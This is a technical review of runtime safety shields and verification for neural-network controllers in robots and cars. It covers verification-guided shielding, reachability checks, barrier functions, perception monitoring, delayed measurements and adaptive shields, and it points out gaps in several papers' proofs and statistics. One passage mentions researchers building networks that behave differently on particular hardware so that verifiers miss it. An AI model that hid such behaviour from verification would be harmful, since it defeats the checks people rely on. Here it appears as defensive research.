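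On a physical indoor robot, the verifier certified 77.1 percent of the input volume, and the shield was active in 7.8 percent of the steps. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, but collided in 5 of 18 runs (27.8 percent) without it. It reached its goal equally often in both cases. This is good evidence that the shield helped, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15 percent with the shield.

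### Four premises of the safety argument

The argument for switching the shield off in certified regions is that the car still stays in the safe set from one cycle to the next. If the car starts a cycle in the safe set, either its input is in a certified region and the network's action keeps it in the set, or its input is outside and the shield does. The car therefore starts the next cycle in the safe set too, and never leaves it. This holds only if the property is sufficient for the whole drive, the certified regions really are safe, the input is accurate at their edges, and the network in the car is the one the verifier analysed.

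In the two-dimensional world, the property only has to cover the next step, because the agent has no momentum and can always take a step short enough to be safe. A car has momentum, so its property must require that each action keep the car in the safe set, not just avoid a collision on the next step.

The robot tasks are less clear. In the 2024 study, the robot measures distances in seven directions, 30 degrees apart. At a distance of one metre, neighbouring rays are about half a metre apart, so a narrow obstacle can stand between them. Corsi, Amir and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the robot follows the listed rules, not that it never collides. One rule for the later indoor robot forbids driving forward when the three central rays all measure less than 20 centimetres. Neighbouring rays are only about 6 centimetres apart at that distance, but a thin table leg could still block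 just one of them. In that case, none of the rules would apply as written. An always-on shield would miss the leg too, because it enforces the same rules.

A shield that runs only some of the time can fail to enforce rules that depend on history, because it has no record of what happened while it was off. For example, the logic used by Corsi, Amir and colleagues can express a rule against choosing the same action in three consecutive states. If the ego car must not accelerate three times in a row, and the shield is off for the first two, it will allow the third. The same problem would affect the water tank described earlier, whose valve must stay open for three seconds, and shields that add up the risks already taken.

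Recording every action while the shield is off is not enough, because the shield still does not check the third acceleration if it happens in a certified region. The map must therefore also take history, such as the number of accelerations so far, as an input. This makes verification harder. The rules in both 2024 tasks concern single steps, so the experiments did not test this problem.

Only the two-dimensional world of 2024 had regions certified by formal proof, and even there the researchers typically counted a violation only if the unsafe action won by a given margin. A box could therefore pass even if an unsafe action narrowly won somewhere inside it. For a strict safety argument, a box should pass only if the safe action wins by a margin everywhere inside it.

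Corsi, Kim and Fox rely on ε-ProVe alone and allow up to 0.5 percent of the certified volume to be unsafe. If the simulated indoor robot spread its time evenly over that volume, this would permit one unsafe action in 200 decisions, or one every 50 seconds. The robots did far better in the tests, but the guarantee is no stronger than that. For the physical robot, they used only 100 samples per box. The paper states 97.6 percent confidence that a given box is at least 99.5 percent safe, but ε-ProVe's formula gives about 39 percent for that many samples.

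A wrong sensor reading matters most near the edge of a region. With the 2-metre error from the earlier example, the shield must stay on up to at least 70.75 metres. The region's lower edge can stay where it is, because the network and the lookup use the same reading.

If the map lookup uses a wrong sensor reading and the shield uses the same one, leaving the shield on would not help, since it would approve the same action. But if the shield has a better or independent sensor, switching it off removes a safeguard. For example, a camera network might misjudge a distance that the shield's radar measures correctly. The lookup uses the camera's figure, finds a certified region and leaves the shield off.

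This could easily happen on the physical indoor robot. When its laser scanner gets no valid reading in some direction, the software records the maximum distance of 3 metres. An obstacle that reflects no light back to the scanner therefore appears as open space, and the robot's input may fall into a certified region.

A verifier analyses the network as a mathematical function, but a car's computer rounds its results, so the order of the operations can change them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a simple example. In double-precision arithmetic with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first.

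Small rounding differences can decide which of a network's two nearly equal scores is higher. Requiring the safe action to win by a margin protects against these errors, but not against sabotage. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes completely on particular hardware or software, and all the verifiers they tested failed to detect this. Verification would also have to model the car's computer, which they argue is much harder.

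Retraining also makes a map invalid, and making a new one took about two hours even for the small agents of 2024. *SafeAdapt* (2026) defines a set of parameter values for which every network is safe in a given task, so an update that stays within the set needs no new check. A similar set could keep a map's certified boxes valid after some retraining. The guarantee assumes that the network always takes its highest-scoring action. If a car's software sometimes chose another action at random, neither the guarantee nor the map would apply.

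The surroundings can change too. If the network's inputs include distances to obstacles, a new obstacle produces a different input, and the map remains valid. If the safety property refers to fixed positions, the new obstacle changes the property. For such cases, *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the safety proof, and if necessary the controller, only around the new obstacle. The repairs succeeded on all four test systems, with five new obstacles, and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch took about 17 times as long where it worked. For an obstacle that stays in place, Lv, Wang and colleagues prefer a single repair to a shield that has to intervene on every visit, but they recommend shields for obstacles that soon disappear.

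### Analysing the network while the robot moves

A robot can also analyse its network during the drive, without a map. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Case Study: Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System* with a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. Its network, with two layers of 64 neurons, had learned to turn left from 100 recorded drives in an area without obstacles. They then placed obstacles in the robot's path.

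Every 0.2 seconds, a tool called POLAR-Express calculates where the network could take the robot over the next ten steps. If this reachable set overlaps an obstacle, a backup controller takes over and steers around it. Meanwhile, the tool keeps analysing the network, which resumes control once its reachable set is clear of obstacles.

The network's only inputs are the robot's position and heading, so the same input can be safe or unsafe depending on where the obstacles are. No map of the input space made in advance could account for this. The calculation during the drive uses the obstacles the robot has just detected, starts from a single state rather than the whole input space, and always applies to the current version of the network.

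Looking 15 steps ahead instead of ten took 0.26 seconds of computing time, longer than the 0.2 seconds available. Looking further ahead also made the robot more cautious. With 30 steps, the backup controller controlled the robot for 32 percent of the trip, compared with 27 percent for ten steps, and the trip took about 89 seconds instead of 78. Yang and colleagues suggest running the analysis only when necessary, which is the same idea as verification-guided shielding. They assume that the backup controller is safe.

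That assumption can fail. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, a small racing car calculates where the network's proposed action would take it within one second. The calculation doesn't analyse the network itself, so it works for networks of any size, including one that steers from camera images. It was allotted 25 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control cycle and missed at most 0.03 percent of its deadlines on the car's own computer.

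Some collisions remained because no one had verified the backup controller. In simulated races between two cars on a track with obstacles, the camera network drove at 1.5 m/s and its opponent at 0.5 m/s. The network crashed in all five runs without the check and in four of five with it. A different controller, which steers towards the largest gap, had no crashes at 0.5 m/s without the check but crashed in every run with it. Looking further ahead prevented all collisions in later tests, but the backup controller then drove much more of the time.

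*Assured runtime monitoring and planning* (Yel, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) describes reachability analysis as hard to use during operation because it requires so much computation. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) speeds it up by using a trained network to predict a vehicle's reachable set directly. However, unless someone proves a limit on the prediction error, the safety check itself depends on an unverified network.

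Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, instead do the computationally heavy analysis of the backup controllers in advance. Their map contains the states from which each backup controller can bring a robot safely back to its path. During the drive, the program uses the map to decide when to switch and which backup controller to use. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle. They tested the system in simulation and on a physical robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. Because the map describes only the backup controllers, engineers can retrain the main network without making a new map.

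## Using the map to decide what the shield does

In verification-guided shielding, the map of unsafe regions only determines when the shield is on. A designer could also use the map to decide what correction the shield makes, for example by making a robot stay farther from obstacles where its network tends to err. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, with a Turtlebot and a small boat that monitors water quality.

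### From unsafe regions to a barrier function

The network receives 15 distance readings from around the vehicle, the vehicle's own position and heading, and the distance and direction of the target. It outputs a forward speed and a turn rate. The method has four steps:

1. During training, record the inputs at which the network's action leads to a collision.
2. After training, write a safety property by hand for the neighbourhood of each recorded input. ε-ProVe then lists the boxes in which the network breaks it.
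3. Cut these boxes out of the neighbourhoods. Everything that remains is the safe set.
4. While the vehicle moves, use a control barrier function to find the smallest changes to speed and turn rate that keep it in the safe set.

Marzari and colleagues expect the map to be valid in unfamiliar surroundings too, because an obstacle 20 centimetres to the left produces the same reading in any room.

One training method ignored collisions, one penalised them, and one treated zero collisions as a constraint. Networks trained by all three methods still collided at the end of training. With the barrier function, none of them collided in 100 simulated runs, and they reached their targets more often.

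The researchers tested the three best networks from the constrained training on a real Turtlebot. With the filter, the success rate rose from 72.7 to 100 percent and the collision rate fell from 24.9 percent to zero. These figures are given as averages over ten runs, but neither ten runs in total nor ten per network can produce 72.7 percent. If there were ten runs in total, seeing no collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26 percent, which is no better than without the filter. With 30 runs, the limit would be 9.5 percent, a clear improvement.

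### Gaps in the safety argument

A barrier function needs a closed safe set, meaning one that includes its own edge, because the edge is where h equals zero. Removing a finite number of closed regions from a closed, bounded set does not always leave a closed set, although Marzari and colleagues argue that it does. For example, if we remove 55 to 68.75 metres, including both end points, from the range 38.75 to 200 metres, the remaining distances come arbitrarily close to 55 but do not include it. The mistake is easy to fix by making each region slightly larger and removing it without its edge.

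A more serious problem is that a vehicle may be unable to stay inside a closed set. Suppose a designer forbids the ego car to be between 55 and 68.75 metres behind the lead car, because its network wrongly keeps its speed there. Both cars are driving at 30 m/s, 69 metres apart, when the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². Even if the ego car immediately brakes at 5 m/s², it enters the forbidden stretch within half a second. A car already 50 metres behind could not drop back to 100 metres without crossing that stretch.

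Braking still keeps the ego car safe at 60 metres, so the shield should change the controller's action there rather than keep the car from reaching that point.

This matters less for the Turtlebot. It is modeled as able to stop instantly, so it can stay in any closed set of positions by standing still. The boat, however, drifts, and a separate controller needs time to bring it to the commanded speed.

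The regions and the barrier function also use different coordinates. A region is a box of network inputs, mainly distance readings, while the barrier function uses positions on the floor. The same readings can occur in many places, so a box of readings doesn't correspond to a single position. The inputs include the vehicle's position, which could be used to locate a region, but then the map would apply to only one arena.

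The printed barrier function is

h = ‖p − p_obs‖² − d_safe², with d_safe = max(σ, ‖p − p_area‖²).

Here p is the vehicle's position, p_obs is the obstacle's position, and p_area is the centre of an unsafe region. The designer chooses the minimum clearance σ to suit the sensor's precision. The vehicle counts as safe if it is at least d_safe from the obstacle.

The required clearance should be larger near an unsafe region, but in this formula it grows as the robot moves away from one. Suppose σ is 0.2 metres and the region's centre coincides with the obstacle. The robot then counts as safe half a metre from the obstacle, where d_safe is 0.25 metres, but unsafe at 2 metres, where d_safe is 4 metres. It counts as safe only between 0.2 metres and 1 metre away. The real robot could hardly have reached all its targets under this rule, so its software probably used a different one. A clearance of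 σ + max(0, R − ‖p − p_area‖), where R is how far the region's influence extends, would increase near the region as intended.

The paper's expression for the rate of change of h treats d_safe as constant, which is correct only when d_safe equals σ. But in that case the barrier function enforces a fixed clearance around each obstacle, and the map has no effect.

The Turtlebot's constraint also wrongly assumes that turning changes the robot's distance from the obstacle, whereas in the stated motion model the robot turns on the spot. If the obstacle is 45 degrees off the robot's heading, the optimisation assigns half of the correction to turning, so the robot approaches the obstacle faster than the barrier function should allow.

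These problems undermine the proof, but the experiments show that the filter works well in practice. In simulation, it prevented collisions for two very different vehicles and three training methods. The experiments do not show whether the map helped, because the researchers compared the filter only with having no filter. A filter with a fixed clearance might have done equally well. On the real robot, collisions accounted for 24.9 of the 27.3 percentage points of failure, so avoiding them explains most of the increase in success.

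### Changing the action before it is too late

Kresse and colleagues use failed verification results to change the controller's actions directly. Their controllers are logic circuits that learn much like neural networks. Each circuit divides the input space into a finite number of cells and assigns one action to each.

The ReachECO method calculates, step by step, which states the controller could reach. If it finds a possible collision, it searches for a different action at the last step. If no action helps, it goes back one step and searches for a plan that stays safe for one step longer. A solver then picks one action for each affected cell so that all the plans work together. The repaired circuit adds a stored correction in these cells and behaves as before everywhere else. In effect, the engineers compute the shield's corrections in advance and build them into the controller.

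In a car-following test, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time. The proofs applied to starting states that covered about 96 percent of the states in the tested range from which braking could prevent a collision. The corrections were mostly near the edge of the dangerous states, even when the method had to find that edge itself. The controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

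| Method | Information supplied | Proved safe | Time | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Dangerous states | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Retraining the logic circuits | Dangerous states | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining ReLU networks, with NCubeV | Dangerous states | Yes | 29 min | 47.8% |
| Adding a patch to a ReLU network, with NCubeV | Dangerous states | Verifier could not check it | 88 s | 1.2% |
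| ReachECO, full braking as the only correction | Collisions only | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Retraining ReLU networks in simulation | Collisions only | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

The patched ReLU network needed the fewest changes, partly because it was safer to begin with. Of the methods that produced a proof, ReachECO was the fastest and changed the fewest actions.

The lead car in this test never changes its speed, which makes the problem much easier. If the ego car drives at 30 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² behind a car that stays at 20 m/s, a 10-metre gap between the bumpers is enough. If the lead car can brake at 8 m/s², the ego car needs 65 metres.

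A map can also lead to unnecessary corrections. In another task, a controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe until ReachECO changed 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues note that some of these cells may have been safe already, because the verifier overestimates where the car can go.

### Counterexamples to the shield

Counterexamples can also help build a shield, but they need not come from the driving network. In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) generate shields as very short programs. Each program calculates a safe command K as a weighted sum of the state variables and compares it with the network's command c. If the two differ by more than a threshold λ, the vehicle carries out K. Otherwise, it carries out c.

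The Aegis method finds the weights iteratively. It starts with a standard controller for a linear approximation of the system and calculates all starting states from which this controller stays safe. Any required starting state outside that set is a counterexample. Aegis adjusts the weights to handle the counterexamples and repeats the calculation until none are left. It then chooses λ by simulating the network and the shield together, looking for a value that avoids violations without many unnecessary overrides.

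Shi and colleagues tested eight simulated systems, including a self-driving car that must stay near the centre of its lane and a platoon of four cars. They report that the shields corrected every unsafe command. A quadcopter's network broke its safety rule in 182 of 1,000 runs without a shield and in none with one. The shields added less than half as much computing time as an earlier method that uses complicated polynomials, and they intervened about a third less often.

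But the proof covers only the linear controller, and the shield also allows network commands that differ from the controller's by less than λ. Suppose the ego car is 38.75 metres behind the lead car, both are travelling at 30 m/s, and the ego car must brake at 5 m/s². With a λ of 0.5 m/s², the shield would let the network brake as weakly as 4.5 m/s². After one second, the car would be up to 2.8 metres short of the distance it needs. For the guarantee to hold, λ would have to shrink to zero at the edge of the safe set.

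*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a similar loop to learn barrier functions. A verifier looks for a state in which the candidate function fails, adds it to the training data, and searches again after the function is retrained. The verifier does not need a driving network, so the barrier function does not depend on one. In Aegis, only λ depends on the network.

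### Retraining and choosing networks

An engineer can also use unsafe regions to improve the network, so that the shield has less to correct. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) draw a small box around the state before each violation during training and merge similar boxes. Later training runs start inside these boxes with a probability that declines over time.

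For a robot-navigation task, Marzari and colleagues used a verifier to measure violation rates in three such boxes. Across four training algorithms, retraining lowered the rate in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest absolute reduction was from 0.59 to 0.22 percent. In one of the two comparisons without a reduction, the rate rose from 0.8 to 1 percent.

All three boxes came from the retraining method's own runs, so the comparison gives little information about the rest of the input space. This matters because Corsi, Amir and colleagues found that unsafe regions move during training, so removing one may create another elsewhere.

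For their robots with large models, Corsi, Kim and Fox propose enlarging the certified volume as a way to limit how much reward the shield can cost. Their limit on the loss is

number of steps × unevenness of visits × uncertified share × highest reward per episode.

For the indoor robot with the off-the-shelf model, an episode can last 500 steps and 8.8 percent of the volume is uncertified. Even if the robot visits all inputs equally often, the limit is 44 times the highest possible reward, which makes it uninformative. For episodes of this length, the limit would be informative only if the uncertified share were below 0.2 percent. A larger certified volume may still help in practice, but the designer cannot use this formula to calculate by how much.

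Engineers can train many networks and choose among them instead of retraining one. Amir, Corsi and colleagues did this with 780 Turtlebot networks in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022). All the networks had success rates of at least 96 percent in training. A verifier checked whether each one would drive into an obstacle when another direction was free, and whether it could get stuck turning left and right forever. Tests on a physical robot confirmed that the rejected networks were flawed.

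Choosing by violation rate alone is less reliable. Corsi, Amir and colleagues measured it for nine robot-navigation networks, each of which collided in 1 to 2 percent of ordinary runs. Among the four trained with the TD3 algorithm, networks with higher violation rates collided more often in runs near the unsafe inputs, from 12 percent of runs at a violation rate of 1.0 percent to 34 percent at 6.5 percent. The five trained with PPO showed no such pattern. The one with the lowest violation rate, 0.8 percent, collided in 19 percent of these runs, and the one with the highest, 2.8 percent, collided in 21 percent.

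They also found lower violation rates in smaller networks. In the same task, the average rate was 1.7 percent for networks with two layers of 32 neurons and 4.6 percent for those with six layers of 256, although both sizes met the same performance threshold.

### Margins for uncertain boundaries

A shield can allow for uncertainty about where an unsafe region ends. With a formally verified map, the shield stays on wherever the verifier has not proved the network safe, as in the ego car example.

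A margin is harder to choose with a statistical map. Corsi, Kim and Fox aim for 99.99 percent confidence that at most 0.5 percent of the certified volume is unsafe, but the unsafe part could be anywhere in that volume and have any shape. With three inputs, an unsafe cube in the corner of a box can take up 0.5 percent of the volume and still extend across 17 percent of the box's width. With the 23 inputs of their custom indoor controller, it could extend across 79 percent. A margin that wide would leave little of the certified box. Formally proving each box safe avoids the problem because it leaves no unsafe part.

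### Shields that work with any network

The main argument against using a map to set the correction is that the right correction depends on the physical situation. At 60 metres and 30 m/s, the ego car must brake at about 1.4 m/s² or more, whichever network is driving. A map shows where one network fails to brake that hard, so it becomes outdated when engineers update the network, while a shield based on distances, speeds and braking limits needs no change.

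The original Simplex design requires a verified backup controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement, so neither the main controller nor the backup has to be verified in advance. The main controller proposes a command, and the backup extends it into a sequence of commands that ends safely, such as by pulling over and stopping. A decision module checks the whole sequence. If the sequence fails the check or the check takes too long, the vehicle continues with the last sequence that passed.

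Mehmood and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe whatever the two controllers output, provided that the vehicle starts with a safe sequence and the decision module accepts only safe sequences and has a correct model of the vehicle and surroundings. They also prove that the main controller always keeps control if each of its commands leaves a safe continuation, the backup finds one, and the decision module recognises it. In a simulation with 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks alone caused a collision. With the architecture, all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

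Shi and colleagues point out that a shield usually needs only the network's inputs and outputs. A manufacturer can therefore shield a network whose supplier keeps its parameters secret, whereas most verifiers need those parameters. The shield in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) is also separate from the learning algorithm, so engineers can choose that algorithm freely.

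Even retraining does not require a map. *Neural Simplex Architecture* retrains the neural controller during operation, with a safe controller ready to take over. Training on the situations that lead to overrides targets mistakes the network makes in actual use. A map also includes mistakes on inputs the car may never receive, but it can reveal a rare failure before the first drive.

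## Where a shield's guarantee stops

A shield guarantees that the car stays in the safe set only if several conditions hold. The shield must receive everything that matters for safety, and receive it in time. The car and the traffic must behave as the model allows, and the fallback must not cause harm that the model leaves out. A proof assumes these conditions and does not establish that they hold on a particular road.

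### A pedestrian missing from the input

The ego car's shield uses distances and speeds that other software estimates from camera, radar or laser readings. It can allow for a known distance error by raising its thresholds by the same amount, and speed errors need a margin too. If the software reports 30 m/s for a lead car driving at 28 m/s, the shield calculates a stopping distance of 56.25 metres for a car that can stop in 49, so its thresholds must rise by 7.25 metres.

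Overlooking a pedestrian is a different kind of error from misjudging a distance, because no distance margin can correct for it. The shield will approve any action that would be safe if the pedestrian were not there.

One reply is a shield for partly observed states, which allows an action only if it is safe in every state that fits the observations. Suppose a pedestrian could step out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead. The ego car may drive on for one second before it reacts, and then brakes at 5 m/s². It can stop in time only if

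v + v²/10 ≤ 20,

which limits its speed v to 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. Researchers have extended probabilistic shields to partly observed models, according to Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a thesis from Graz University of Technology.

This works for the van because the sensors register that something blocks the view, but it does not work for a visible pedestrian whom the software misses, unless the model includes such failures. Könighofer and colleagues suggest giving sensor faults a small probability, but that probability is hard to choose. If a detector misses a visible pedestrian in 1 percent of images and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person five times in a row is one in ten billion. But consecutive misses often have the same cause, such as low sun, so the chance of five in a row may be much closer to 1 percent.

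Engineers can also verify part of the perception system. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, examined an Audi network that turns camera images directly into the next waypoint and heading for the car. They wanted to prove, for example, that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. But no one can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on millions of pixels, and the whole network was too large to verify. They therefore worked with the last few layers, where the network has reduced the image to a short list of numbers:

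1. Train a small extra network to recognise from this list whether the road bends to the right.
2. Run the training images through the main network and record the range of each number, for example from −0.1 to 0.6.
3. Prove that no list within these ranges makes the extra network report a right-hand bend while the main network steers far to the left.
4. During the drive, compare each new list with the recorded ranges and raise a warning if it falls outside.

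The proof holds only for lists within the recorded ranges, and the monitor in step 4 checks that they are. The ranges alone were often too loose for a proof, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring numbers.

Researchers used images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway to prove that the network never steers far to the left in a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead there, which would also take the car off the road. They suspect the network itself is the main reason this second proof failed.

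The extra network may also fail to recognise some bends, and the proof does not cover those. The monitor cannot detect information that earlier layers have discarded. When Cheng and colleagues trained an extra network to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. Earlier layers could discard information about a pedestrian in the same way while every number stays within its usual range.

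A year later, *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) connected perception errors to the vehicle's motion. The method first calculates how far a limited disturbance of the image can shift the perception network's estimate, then every state the vehicle could reach if the controller acts on estimates with errors of that size. If none of these states is unsafe, the vehicle is safe for the period under study.

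The method assumes that the network makes no errors on undisturbed images, so it does not cover a pedestrian the network misses in an ordinary image. Wang and colleagues also demonstrated the two steps separately. For the first, they used small networks that classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The 2025 verification competition included generated vehicle images, which are closer to driving than digits are.

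A map of the driving network's unsafe regions does not help when the perception network misses a pedestrian, because the driving network's action may be correct for an empty road. Verification can help only if it also covers the perception network.

### Old observations

Suppose the shield's measurements are half a second old. They put the lead car 70 metres ahead, with both cars at 30 m/s, and the network proposes to keep speed. With current measurements the shield would allow this, because the threshold is 68.75 metres. But the ego car has driven another 15 metres since then, and the lead car may have started braking immediately after the measurement. The lead car could still stop 56.25 metres beyond its measured position, so the threshold for keeping speed rises to

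5 + 15 + 30 + 90 − 56.25 = 83.75 metres.

Prebet and colleagues' formula gives the same result for a control cycle of 1.5 seconds instead of one. At a distance of 70 metres, a shield that ignored the delay would let the ego car keep its speed. If the lead car had braked at once, the ego car would hit it at about 42 km/h.

| Action | Threshold with current measurements | Threshold with measurements half a second old |
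|---|---|---|
| Brake now | 38.75 m | 53.75 m |
| Keep speed | 68.75 m | 83.75 m |
| Accelerate | 89.15 m | 104.15 m |

These figures assume that the ego car kept its speed during the half second. If it had accelerated at 3 m/s² instead, the threshold for keeping its new speed would be 94.85 metres. The shield must therefore store the car's recent actions as well as the last measurement.

Cano Córdoba applies this reasoning to models with finitely many states. The shield computes every state the car could be in now, given the old measurement and the actions since then, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. If the delay varies, the shield uses the longest one. The table of allowed actions needs a separate entry for each possible sequence of recent actions, so with three actions and a delay of three steps, it needs 27 entries for every state.

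When the shield has to replace an action, it can choose the safe action that leads to the states that tolerate the most delay, or the one that leads the most steps away from any unsafe state. In a grid world where a robot had to avoid a child, these rules usually picked the same action, but Cano Córdoba proves that in other models the two rules can differ by any amount.

Delay also made the robot less effective at its task, collecting treasures. With a shield that listed the safe actions in advance, it collected about 50 treasures in 2,000 steps without delay but only 30 with a delay of three steps. The number of interventions rose from 117 to 182.

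For the driving tests, Cano Córdoba made the standard driver in the CARLA simulator more reckless and added shields for delays of up to 1.5 seconds. In one test, another car approached the same crossing and could brake or accelerate at any time. In the other, pedestrians stood near a crosswalk and could move one metre in any direction every half second. With longer delays, the shields braked earlier and for longer. They prevented collisions in all the scenarios.

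Computing the shield for the crossing took 1.5 seconds without delay and 167 seconds with a delay of 1.5 seconds. As printed, the safety property forbids the two cars from being equally far from the crossing, even when both are 80 metres away, so some of the interventions may have been unnecessary. Because the grid was coarse, the car occasionally entered states for which the shield had no safe action, although no violation followed. Cano Córdoba does not define what the shield does in such states.

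A map of the network's unsafe regions can show the effect of delayed measurements. With current measurements, the example network's only unsafe region runs from 55 to 68.75 metres. With measurements half a second old, that region extends to 83.75 metres, and a second one appears from 95 to 104.15 metres, where the network accelerates too early. If engineers used the original map to decide when to switch the shield on, it would be off in both added stretches.

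### Wrong models of cars and traffic

A shield's model can be wrong about the car itself, as in the highway simulator whose "brake" command could increase the speed. Cautious assumptions protect against many such errors but make the car slow and hesitant. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* describes shields that start with cautious assumptions and relax them as measurements come in. An engineer proves in advance that the controller is safe as long as the limits assumed for the unknown quantities are correct, and a separate program estimates those limits during operation.

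In one of the paper's examples, how strongly a train responds to its brakes is unknown, and the same idea applies to the ego car. Suppose each measurement of the car's full braking has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the designer accepts a one-in-a-million chance of overestimating the brakes. A single measurement of 5.24 m/s² then lets the designer assume only 2.86 m/s², and the threshold for keeping speed is about 136 metres. Averaging n independent measurements divides the standard deviation of the error by √n. If 100 measurements average 5.24 m/s², the designer can assume 5 m/s², and the threshold falls to the earlier 68.75 metres.

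Each estimate uses part of a total risk budget. Once the budget is used up, the limits stay fixed. The program that selects the measurements must not use their values, because it could then pick only the favourable ones. It also must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

These shields can also tighten again. In another example, a train runs on a track whose unknown slope can change only gradually. A slope measurement becomes less informative with every metre travelled, so the shield becomes more conservative until the next measurement. For a car, road grip could take the place of slope. But the method needs a limit on how quickly grip can change, and grip can change almost instantly at the edge of a patch of ice.

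The case studies covered trains, a robot that had to find a bridge in the dark, and aircraft that had to avoid each other. No shielded agent crashed. In the aircraft task, the agent earned an average reward of 6.6 with the adaptive shield and 4.5 when the shield's estimates stayed fixed. Without a shield it earned 6.7, but crashed about 987 times in training and 25 times in the tests.

Measurements can relax the assumption about the ego car's brakes, but not the assumption about the lead car's. A lead car that has braked gently for an hour may still be able to brake at 8 m/s². In the aircraft task, the shield treats another aircraft as an opponent until observations establish that it follows the avoidance rules. Human drivers follow no fixed rule that a shield could confirm this way.

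Könighofer and colleagues mention another kind of adaptation, in which a probabilistic shield becomes stricter when the agent's behaviour approaches unsafe regions and more lenient as the agent improves. This changes how much risk the shield accepts but does not correct a wrong estimate of the risk.

Probabilistic models need realistic figures for human behaviour. Cano Córdoba's second driving study used a probabilistic shield in a simulated car park, for a self-parking car whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning. At every step, the shield's model draws a new random speed and direction for each pedestrian, regardless of the previous ones, with children moving more erratically than adults. After nine steps, a modelled pedestrian is typically only three times as far from the starting point as after one step, whereas a person walking steadily across the car's path is nine times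 as far. Cano Córdoba acknowledges this weakness but considers it minor because pedestrians are slow.

The study compared the shield with automatic emergency braking in 20 arrangements of pedestrians:

| Average | Emergency braking only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |
| Time with emergency braking active | 19% | 8% | – |
| Use of the brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
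| Jerk (change in acceleration) | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |

The shield alone gave a smoother ride at about the same distance, although results varied widely between arrangements. The thesis gives no collision counts, so the comparison is better evidence about comfort than about safety.

Designers can estimate probabilities from data instead, but a small sample may be misleading. Suppose the lead car brakes hard in 2 of 100 recorded situations. The estimate is 2 percent, but at 95 percent confidence the true figure could be as high as 7 percent. If hard braking leaves a 50 percent chance of a collision, the estimated risk is 1 percent, but the true risk could be 3.5 percent. A shield with a 2 percent limit that relied on the estimate would allow the action, even though the true risk could be over the limit.

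*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates a range for each probability and assumes the worst values within those ranges. Its shield also keeps a budget for the total risk. Before each action, the agent must assign a risk budget to each possible next state so that the average, even in the worst case, does not exceed the remaining budget.

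This avoids the problem in Heck and colleagues' coin-toss example, where the shield had to judge each junction without knowing what the controller would do at the other. Here the agent has to commit in advance, so if it reserves all the allowed risk for the left junction, it has none left for the right. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the limit as long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges. Under mild conditions, the shield also permits every controller that is safe for all probabilities in the ranges.

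The tests used a grid world, a version of Pac-Man and a media-streaming task, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields based on simple estimates often fell short of the required level of safety when there were few samples. The new shields met it, but they earned less reward with small samples, and in one Pac-Man variant the smallest samples were too small to produce a shield.

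No number of samples can prove that an event is impossible. The method therefore requires knowing in advance which events can occur, or that every possible event has at least some minimum probability. For a motorway, designers would have to make one of these assumptions about wrong-way drivers and falling loads. If the samples come from a simulator, the ranges describe the simulator's traffic, which may differ from real traffic.

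A map of the network's unsafe regions depends on the same assumptions about brakes and traffic as the shield. If engineers overestimate how hard the car can brake, both will be wrong in the same places. An adaptive shield would need a map that changes with its estimates, for example one that takes the guaranteed braking as an input.

### When the override does harm

A shield that accounts only for the car ahead treats braking as free of risk. Suppose another car follows the ego car at 30 m/s with a gap of 20 metres, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. If the shield brakes for one second and then lets the ego car continue at 25 m/s, the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres. If the ego car brakes to a standstill, the following car would need a gap of 45 metres to avoid hitting it, so the two collide. When a false reading triggers the braking, a collision can therefore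 depend on how soon the shield receives a correct reading and releases the brakes.

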